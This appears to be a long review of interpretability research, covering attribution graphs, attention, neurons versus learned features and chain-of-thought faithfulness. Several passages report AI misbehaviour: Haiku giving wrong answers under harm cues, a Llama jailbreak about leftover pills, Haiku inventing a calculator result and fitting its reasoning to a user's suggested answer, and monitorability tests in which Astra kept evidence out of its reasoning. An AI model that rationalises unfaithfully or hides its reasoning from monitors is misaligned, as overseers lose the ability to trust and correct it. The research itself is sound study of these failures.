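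The method explains attention scores, but a head's attention pattern depends on how those scores compare across positions. A head may attend to one position mainly because something lowered the score of another, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) still describes the field as lacking tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token, and proposes splitting the space of queries and keys into a few readable components.

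Open tools now do some of this. In Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, each attention node lists the query and key features that explain where it attends. A more drastic option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections drop to zero. Over ten graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution through attention. But the graphs then explain the retrained model rather than the one people were already using.

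### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Attention was the main part of the explanation in a study of how Haiku withholds information. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

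The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so Haiku's errors didn't come from failing to represent which answer was true. The attention heads often attended to the wrong option, which also rules out the explanation that they picked the right answer as usual and a late step reversed it.

The researchers then looked at the pairs of features behind the attention scores. One query feature, which they call "refuse and redirect", is active in ordinary text where an assistant notices harm in a request and offers an alternative. It barely interacts with the "correct answer" features, but it does interact with features that detect harmful content at the answer options, and this lowers the attention score. For one such pair, the effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. This reduction competes with the usual pull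 towards the correct answer, and the wrong option often ends up slightly ahead.

Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only as a query input to some of the middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that it acts through attention. The harm-detection feature's role is less certain. Suppressing that feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answer, while boosting it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Reconstruction errors also interact with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways the team hasn't worked out.

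Random guessing between two options gives 50%, and a model that deliberately chose the wrong one would score close to zero. An accuracy of 48.1% therefore fits interference between two signals better than a strategy of deceiving the user. The model without fine-tuning scored 100% even with the harmful statements, but nobody has established whether fine-tuning created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, comparable to those a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

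### Heads with several jobs

A label such as "answer selection head" describes what a head does on the prompts in one study. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that shows a head's behaviour over a broad sample of text, and used it to re-examine heads in Haiku.

Earlier research had found an early-layer head that helps track the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it has two other jobs. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same with long words, such as from "ability" back to "interpret". The head's internal activations form a separate cluster for each job, but the team still hadn't fully characterised any of them. When they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to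 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed.

The answer selection head from the multiple-choice work looks different. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also operates in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers, and in each case it copies content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. The team's best guess is that this is one general job, but they admit they can't test that properly because they lack a description precise enough to predict what the head will do on new text.

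A clean experimental result for a third head did not fully explain its behaviour. In 98% of 185 sentences that wrongly list a foreign city among a country's cities, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. The same pattern was hard to recognise in ordinary text. In one case, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the unrelated word "a" because an earlier head had written features for Zambia at that position.

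These results limit what one can conclude from switching off a head, since that also removes whatever else the head was doing. Transcoders partly solve this problem for MLP layers, but Luger and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how to do the same for attention. A head can have several jobs, one job might be spread over several heads, and even a single job may depend on too many dimensions at once for a person to describe. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

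### Features that stayed off

Sometimes a model produces an output because a feature was not active. For example, Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport because "known answer" features switch off the "can't answer" features. Those features then have zero activation, so they have no nodes in the graph. A graph of a hallucination would likewise omit the most important fact, that the usual refusal did not occur.

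Suppose, with invented numbers, that general chat features contribute +3 to a "can't answer" feature and "known answer" features contribute −5. The total is −2, so the feature stays off. Without the "known answer" features, the total would be +3 and the feature would be active. The method can compute both contributions even though the feature is off, but someone has to choose which of tens of millions of inactive features to examine.

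Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive features by comparing pairs of prompts. They ran the same question about Michael Jordan and about the fictional Michael Batkin, and considered every feature that was active on at least one prompt. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so the team could add them to Jordan's graph and see what suppressed them. This works well if the researcher already suspects what the model might have done instead, but relying on that suspicion gives up some of the method's main advantage, that a graph can reveal a mechanism nobody had thought of. The team suggests automating the search by switching off active features one at a time and noting which inactive ones come on.

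### Where errors block the trail

Ameisen and colleagues also asked Haiku, in jumbled letters and erratic capitals, for malware that searches a computer for passwords. Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Because error nodes have no inputs, the team couldn't trace how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful.

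They think this is unsurprising, since the text is so unlike the ordinary text on which the transcoder does well. But it is a problem for safety research, because people who try to get past a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways on purpose. An average score over ordinary prompts gives little indication of how well a graph will do on their prompts.

The obvious remedy is a more accurate transcoder, but progress is slow. Zhuo and colleagues' method raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over a version that gives each layer an equal number of active features, with the same total in both.

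### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph explains one output. To know how a model adds numbers or when it refuses requests, a researcher needs connections that hold across prompts. Virtual weights seem to provide these, because the direct weight between two features is the same on every input.

The weights between features are useful in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. The link from specific kinds of harm to Haiku's general "harmful request" features also came from such weights.

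Outside such domains, interference between features that are never active together obscures the meaningful connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied single-prompt graphs mainly to avoid this problem.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to correct for interference with statistics on which features are active together. If V is the virtual weight from a source feature s to a target feature t, the corrected weight is

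V × E[a(s) · a(t)] / E[a(t)]

where a(s) and a(t) are the activations and E is the average over a large body of text. A pair that is never active together gets zero, however large V is. But a tiny V can now rank near the top if the two features are often active together. The correction also deletes real suppression. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and their connection gets zero as well. Neither version of V includes influence that passes through attention heads.

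In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference directly in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They estimated each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions. For a sample of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is how much worse the predictions become on average without the weight.

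The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has is harmful. It does little damage because other paths outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from the same token. Both ends of this connection are ordinary tokens, so a poor choice of features can't be the cause.

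Much of the interference can be removed with little harm to the model. Deleting the least effective 70% of the weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1 (the loss was about 3.3 at the end of training). But the remaining 15% is still some 50 million weights, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The filter doesn't seem to be the reason so many remain, since almost half of a random sample of weights had a positive average helpfulness. A more hopeful estimate is that about 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but finding them would require a measurement that takes a lot of computation even for this tiny model. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a whole model, and that researchers need better units than the ones in their study.

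### Splitting, grouping and labelling

Even on a single prompt, the features are often narrower than the concepts a reader cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had narrower features. In a related problem, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, which can leave, for example, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

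A smaller transcoder would have broader features but capture less of the model. Researchers therefore group narrow features into supernodes by hand. This probably loses information and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because different features in a supernode may be active on each. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that the grouping takes a researcher one to two hours per graph.

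Patel and colleagues automate the grouping of features with a language model (GPT-5 mini), which writes a short description of each feature, sorts the descriptions into groups, and then tidies up the result. Processing a small graph costs 3 to 6 cents, and one with about 585 nodes costs 61 cents. They compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. Given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, a language model found the one feature that belonged to the group 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. When it had to recognise text on which the group's features were active, it scored 82% for both. The first test favours the automatic method because that method forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses.

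The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions such as the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. The team also used the pipeline without a target in mind, annotating graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. Another model picked the ten most promising, and the team judged two of those interesting. In one, Gemma continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the prompt doesn't mention water.

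The pipeline ignores where a feature is active in the model and the prompt, and which other features it connects to. Its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to recover the known structure. Other methods use more evidence about what features do. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, for example, groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts written by a language model.

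*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the units in a circuit by which words of the prompt activate them and which outputs they promote. A language model describes each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real behaviour. On eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question, the language model's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.77 and a human expert's scored 0.78. For the outputs, the language model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the language model's result is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score.

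ADAG then analysed the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from start to finish without human labels. Switching off the group it had labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", as in the earlier human-led studies.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a known jailbreak in which a user in a hurry complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills. Llama sometimes recommends taking all of them, and in the team's test 28% of its responses gave harmful advice. Switching off a group of 13 units that respond to the word "pills", which ADAG had labelled as a safety redirect, raised this to 88%. Doubling the activity of a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. The interventions also damaged the model somewhat, raising the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21% in the first case and 13% in the second. Still, the labels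 pointed to parts of the model that matter for the behaviour. A person had to choose the number of groups, and the analysis didn't cover why attention heads attend where they do. ADAG didn't need a transcoder, because the units in these circuits were the model's own neurons.

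## Should circuits be traced through learned features or through neurons?

ADAG can trace circuits through a model's own neurons because most of the method doesn't depend on a transcoder. The output of an MLP layer is already a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(y) = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

Each h is a neuron's activation on the current input, and each w is the fixed vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. Some models also add a constant. The sum is exact, so a graph that includes every active neuron needs no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neurons could replace transcoder features and still produce useful insights. They chose transcoders because the resulting circuits were simpler and easier to interpret, which they thought justified the training.

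### The case for learned features

The argument for features is based on superposition. If a model spreads each concept over many neurons, one step of reasoning takes up many nodes in a graph of neurons, and most of those nodes are hard to label. A transcoder can have as many features as researchers have the compute to train, so it has room for a separate feature for each concept.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared transcoder features with neurons directly. Their neuron baseline set neurons below an activation threshold to zero. Neurons are easier to interpret when they fire more strongly, so a high threshold leaves readable neurons but discards much of the computation. Transcoder features beat the thresholded neurons on automated tests of interpretability and on measures of the graphs.

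This is a weak version of the neuron approach, though, because a neuron can fire strongly without affecting the output being explained, and circuit tracing normally selects nodes by their influence on that output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that the 2025 comparison never ran the tracing method itself on neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

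Arora and Wu's team at the research lab Transluce first released this work in November 2025, before ADAG. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form ("does") to the wrong one ("do"). They ranked the neurons by influence on this preference, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, and removing them almost eliminated it. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about as large to do equally well.

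Earlier studies had found neurons much less suitable than learned features, and the team gives two reasons. First, those studies treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which creates pressure during training for individual hidden neurons to be meaningful, but there is no similar pressure on the output coordinates. Switching to the hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the studies used a noisy scoring method. The remaining gap closed when the team replaced it with one that, like circuit tracing, freezes the nonlinear steps and needs only one backward pass.

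The result is limited because the benchmark covers only simple grammar and the comparison was with SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders. A small set of neurons can also have many connections, and preserving just over 80% of the preference took about 100,000 edges. On the Dallas question, the method found 257 influential neurons, from which the researchers hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

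Both of those tasks came from researchers who already had a mechanism in mind. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons without choosing a task first. On 10 million prompts, they recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to split the resulting network into groups. On new prompts, they tested whether removing a group changed the prediction, and whether the prediction stayed the same when they kept the group but removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

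One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the prediction drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four neurons that are influential on almost any text gave a median of just 0.053, even though the six layers have 86,016 neurons in total. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect because the others made up for it, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them mattered.

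Such groups are not yet a general way to explain a model. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. On 3.3% of new prompts, the group accounted for twelve or more layers. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token of each prompt, so they would have missed any mechanism that spans several positions, and their figures don't show how much of the model small groups of neurons could explain.

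### Does a neuron have one job?

The boldest case for neurons is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published in October 2026 and describes as a working hypothesis. Its main estimate concerns the "poles" of neurons in Qwen3-32B. In most current models, a neuron reads two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU stays near zero for negative inputs, so the first factor works as a gate. Because the second factor can have either sign, the neuron can add a multiple of w or of −w when the gate is open. Each sign is a pole, and a neuron may do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

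In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When researchers counted only strong activations, about 97% of poles showed no arbitrary mixture of functions, but that figure comes from small samples.

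The essay also withdraws the standard example of superposition, the car signal spread over dog neurons in InceptionV1, which Cammarata helped discover. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination. The network's last layer was hard to interpret because of flaws in the architecture. After ordinary improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata explains most of the remaining odd combinations in language models as the result of neurons coming to detect related patterns. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

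*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that accompany the essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer sends a token to only a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They then traced what activates each neuron and what its output affects in different contexts, and clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team says some neurons really are polysemantic.

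AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron. A harder test was to replace the neuron's real activations with token-by-token predictions based on the description, and measure how much of the damage from removing the neuron this repaired. For strong activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neurons do when they fire strongly, but less of what they do otherwise.

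Two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The reply also notes that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert in each layer untouched. If that expert is counted, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

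These numbers are the best argument for features. The CLT for Haiku has about 235 active features per token, roughly a thousandth of the number of neurons the largest Gemma 3 model needs. The comparison is very uneven because the models differ and a replacement model is much less accurate. The grammar circuits also show that a graph for one output needs far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction does.

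Some neurons also have clearly unrelated triggers. *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a way to split neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in the smallest Gemma 3 model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. This neuron scored 0.93 on an automated interpretability test, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning.

A model this small may have too few neurons. According to *Complete or Sparse* (2026), a mathematical analysis of neural coding, the best code gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons and concepts occur rarely, but spreads concepts over several neurons if there are too few. Cammarata instead expects a model with few neurons to use them for broader concepts. In vision models of very different sizes, the smaller ones did this, for example with one neuron for all cars, and didn't mix unrelated concepts.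 Nobody has settled which of these happens in large language models.

### What activates a neuron and what it adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that many neurons look incoherent because researchers label them by the text that activates them. In this study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, they instead judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on unrelated questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description based on the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

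Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read what a neuron adds. Anthropic describes the lens as a method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one matrix per layer. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model state a fact wrongly, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

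The 1% figure is compatible with the examples in *DUNE* because they concern different things. A neuron can add only w or −w, at varying strength, whatever activates it, so it is much easier for a neuron to be consistent in what it adds than in what activates it. The lens is also an average, so it could miss an effect that occurs only in unusual contexts.

Circuit tracing needs labels for both what activates a neuron and what it adds, because the neuron's incoming edges depend on the first and its outgoing edges on the second. Having several unrelated triggers matters little in a graph for one prompt, because the incoming edges show which trigger activated the neuron. It becomes a problem when a researcher wants a description of the neuron that holds on every prompt, or wants to predict when it will fire.

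Neurons also need no extra training, so researchers can examine a new or partly trained model immediately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. For detection, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

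### Training a model to be readable

A third approach is to train a model from the start to have neurons and connections that are easy to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

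The team wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
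2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, with no error terms. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention on the prompt that suggested it.

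Follow-up work supports this. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that even many single weights in such models can each be explained. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead limits how many neurons can fire at once. Given a description of a neuron in this model, a language model correctly predicted whether the neuron would fire on a new text about 87% of the time, compared with about 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss (guessing would score 50%).

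The drawback is that nobody uses these models. Gao and colleagues call them extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely to ever match the most capable systems. The researchers have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In preliminary work, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. But the sparse model is still a substitute for the existing one, and its mechanisms could differ from the original's, as a transcoder's can.

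### A test that could decide it

Since well before the neuron studies, researchers have disagreed about whether any substitute is worth its error. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one SAE into a model usually makes its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. In reply, Neel Nanda guessed that SAEs could still be useful. Neurons avoid this error, and they can't introduce shortcuts that the model doesn't take. They lose that advantage if a person has to discard most of them to get a readable graph.

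A fair test would therefore hold readability fixed. Researchers would trace the same prompts in one open model through neurons, per-layer transcoders and a CLT, using the same attribution method. Each graph would get the same number of labelled groups, with the labels final before any experiment began. Someone who sees only the labelled graph would predict how the model's answer changes when something else changes.

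The change used to test the graphs can favour one kind, since switching off neurons suits neuron graphs and boosting features suits feature graphs. Editing the prompt, or replacing a whole layer's activations with those from another prompt, favours neither. The test prompts should also include unfamiliar material. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes using jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

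If neuron graphs predicted the answers as well as feature graphs of the same size, there would be little reason to train a transcoder. If neuron graphs needed hundreds of groups of neurons to match a few dozen groups of features, the transcoder would be worth using despite its error, at least on prompts where that error is small. The grammar benchmark tests part of this, but without transcoders. Patel and colleagues ran their annotation pipeline on both transcoder features and neurons for 100 questions about capitals, which they describe as a first step towards a systematic comparison.

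## Does a model's written reasoning match its internal computation?

Many models write out a chain of thought, a step-by-step account of their reasoning, before they answer. Developers and auditors read this text to find out why a model gave an answer, and often have a second model scan it for signs of misbehaviour. This takes far less work than tracing circuits and doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such a chain of thought faithful. Faithful reasoning can contain mistakes, and a correct argument is unfaithful if the model got its answer some other way.

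A chain of thought can contribute to a model's answer, because every token the model writes becomes input that later steps can use. But the model can also take steps that it never writes down. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku continues with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9" by default. When the context shows that another operation follows, these features also feed circuits that use the 9 as an intermediate result.

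### Explanations after the answer

Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was that it carried the 1, but its computation was very different. When the researchers traced how Haiku produced the "95" in that conversation, they found the same parallel paths as when it was given only the sum.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch between how Haiku adds and how it says it adds to two separate kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add by forming circuits during training that compute the sum. Nothing in this process makes its explanations match those circuits.

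Sometimes the written reasoning does match the internal computation. In the preeclampsia case, Haiku went on to write that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, which matched the circuit behind its answer. In the heart failure case, it wrote that chest pain would point to something more acute, but the graph was too unclear to show whether that was its reason.

### Three traced chains of thought

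Lindsey and colleagues also traced numbers that Haiku wrote partway through a chain of thought, in three versions of a maths problem.

One version requires the square root of 0.64. The graph shows Haiku computing the square root of 64, which is 8, so the written step matches the circuit.

Another prompt requires the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. It gives a number and says it used a calculator, which it doesn't have. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation, which suggests that Haiku was guessing. The team calls this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, making something up without regard for the truth. The evidence for guessing is limited because the transcoder may have missed some of the computation. For instance, Haiku might favour certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

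In the third version, the user asks for the same cosine but says they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The solution requires multiplying the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 combine with features for 5 and for dividing by 5 to activate a "4 / 5 → 0.8" group, which promotes the digit 8. Haiku then presents 0.8 as the cosine, and multiplying it by 5 gives the user's answer. The true cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so a rough check might not reveal the error.

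The team tested this path by suppressing each group of features in turn, and each time activity fell in the groups further along the path. Suppressing the "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" features made an answer starting with 8 less likely. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 also moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8.

They then changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku consistently produced a chain of thought that ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, it always got 8 and ended with the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This test strongly supports the graphs because it changes only the prompt. For the same reason, anyone who suspected the problem could have exposed Haiku's dependence on the hint without seeing inside the model. The graph also shows that Haiku derived the number from the hint by division.

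The team acknowledges that its examples are somewhat artificial and that it had a clear guess about what it would find. An auditor usually isn't examining a short maths problem and doesn't have a good guess about what they will find. Scale is another obstacle, because each graph explains only one token. Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two per graph for a 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, tracing every token in a 1,000-token chain of thought would take 17 to 33 hours.

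### Detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trace only a few tokens per sentence to reduce computation. They first find tokens where the model was uncertain what to write next. They then replace each one, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. They use the tokens with the largest effects to build a small attribution graph for that sentence.

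A neural network compresses each sentence's graph into a vector, which serves as the internal account of the sentence. For the external account, the team averages the model's layer-15 activations over the sentence and passes the result through another small network. They then build two graphs of the whole chain of thought, one from each kind of vector. Each sentence is a node, with links to the next sentence and to later sentences with similar vectors. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs:

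score = min Σ [α (A(i,j) − B(k,l))² + (1 − α) ‖x(i) − z(k)‖²] π(i,k) π(j,l)

Here x(i) is the external vector of sentence i, and A(i,j) is the strength of its link to sentence j. The internal graph has vectors z and links B. π(i,k) is how much of external sentence i is paired with internal sentence k, and the minimum is over all allowed pairings. The constant α sets the weight of the links relative to the vectors.

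The data are chains of thought that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote for four sets of questions, on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. People labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. Training lowers the score of faithful chains and raises the score of unfaithful ones above a margin.

The detector agreed with the human labels on 69% of the logic chains and 78% of the misconception chains. It scored 77% and 78% on algebra and biology, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which. A language model that judged only the text scored 53%, 61%, 74% and 70% on the four sets, so the detector's lead was clear on logic and misconceptions but smaller on algebra and biology. On F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, the detector led by only 1.4 points on logic. The paper's random baseline scored between 36% and 43%, although a fair coin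 should be right about half the time whatever the mix of labels. This suggests small test sets or an unusual baseline, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

### Could transcoder errors produce the score?

Transcoder errors could affect the measured distance, and the experiments by Shen and colleagues don't rule this out. Their sentence graphs have nodes for tokens, features and outputs but none for errors, and they don't report how accurately the transcoders reconstruct the model's computation on these texts. If a transcoder does badly on a sentence full of technical biology, the graph will lack part of the computation, and the distance may grow even if the sentence is faithful.

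Such errors would only add noise if they were equally common in faithful and unfaithful chains. But a model may well rationalise more on difficult or unusual questions, where transcoders may also do worse. A detector trained on these chains could then use reconstruction error as a sign of unfaithfulness and still do well on test questions from the same source.

This is more of a concern because the external account consists of activations from the same model. The score therefore compares a direct reading of the model with a reading through the transcoder, and anything the transcoder misses can contribute to the difference.

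Some of the results are hard to explain by a general error rate alone. In chains that justify an answer the model had already settled on, the mismatch was mainly in the sentence vectors (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.22 for the links). In chains whose steps don't really connect the question to the answer, the mismatch was mainly in the links (0.61, against 0.24 for the sentence vectors). A detector trained on biology did as well on logic as one trained on logic, but transfer to or from algebra was mostly poor.

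Researchers could test this directly by training a classifier on reconstruction error alone and comparing its performance with the detector's. They could also swap each sentence's circuit for one from an unrelated sentence, which should greatly reduce the detector's performance if the circuits matter. The paper's ablations change how the method selects tokens, links sentences and encodes circuits, so they don't answer this question.

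The accuracy figures are also limited because they measure agreement with annotators, who read the chains and judged observable signs of unfaithfulness. If the detector found unfaithful reasoning that no reader could recognise, the benchmark would count it as a mistake.

### What developers measured in 2026

Developers usually measure whether a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model did, which OpenAI calls monitorability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, the model performs a task and a monitor (GPT-5.6 Sol) answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced the answer or whether the model cheated on a coding task. OpenAI then checks the monitor's answer against the known truth. The metric, g-mean², multiplies the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor flags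 by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain-of-thought lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some empty or nearly empty, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

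The mismatch between written reasoning and internal computation remained in two tests, one of which used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared independent of it, much as Haiku's did with the suggested answer of 4. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so reading only the chain of thought would have missed information in the answer.

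OpenAI also measured how well the models can control what they write in their reasoning. The tests pair ordinary exam questions with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told not to think about a history question in its reasoning, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so the answer didn't come from the written text.

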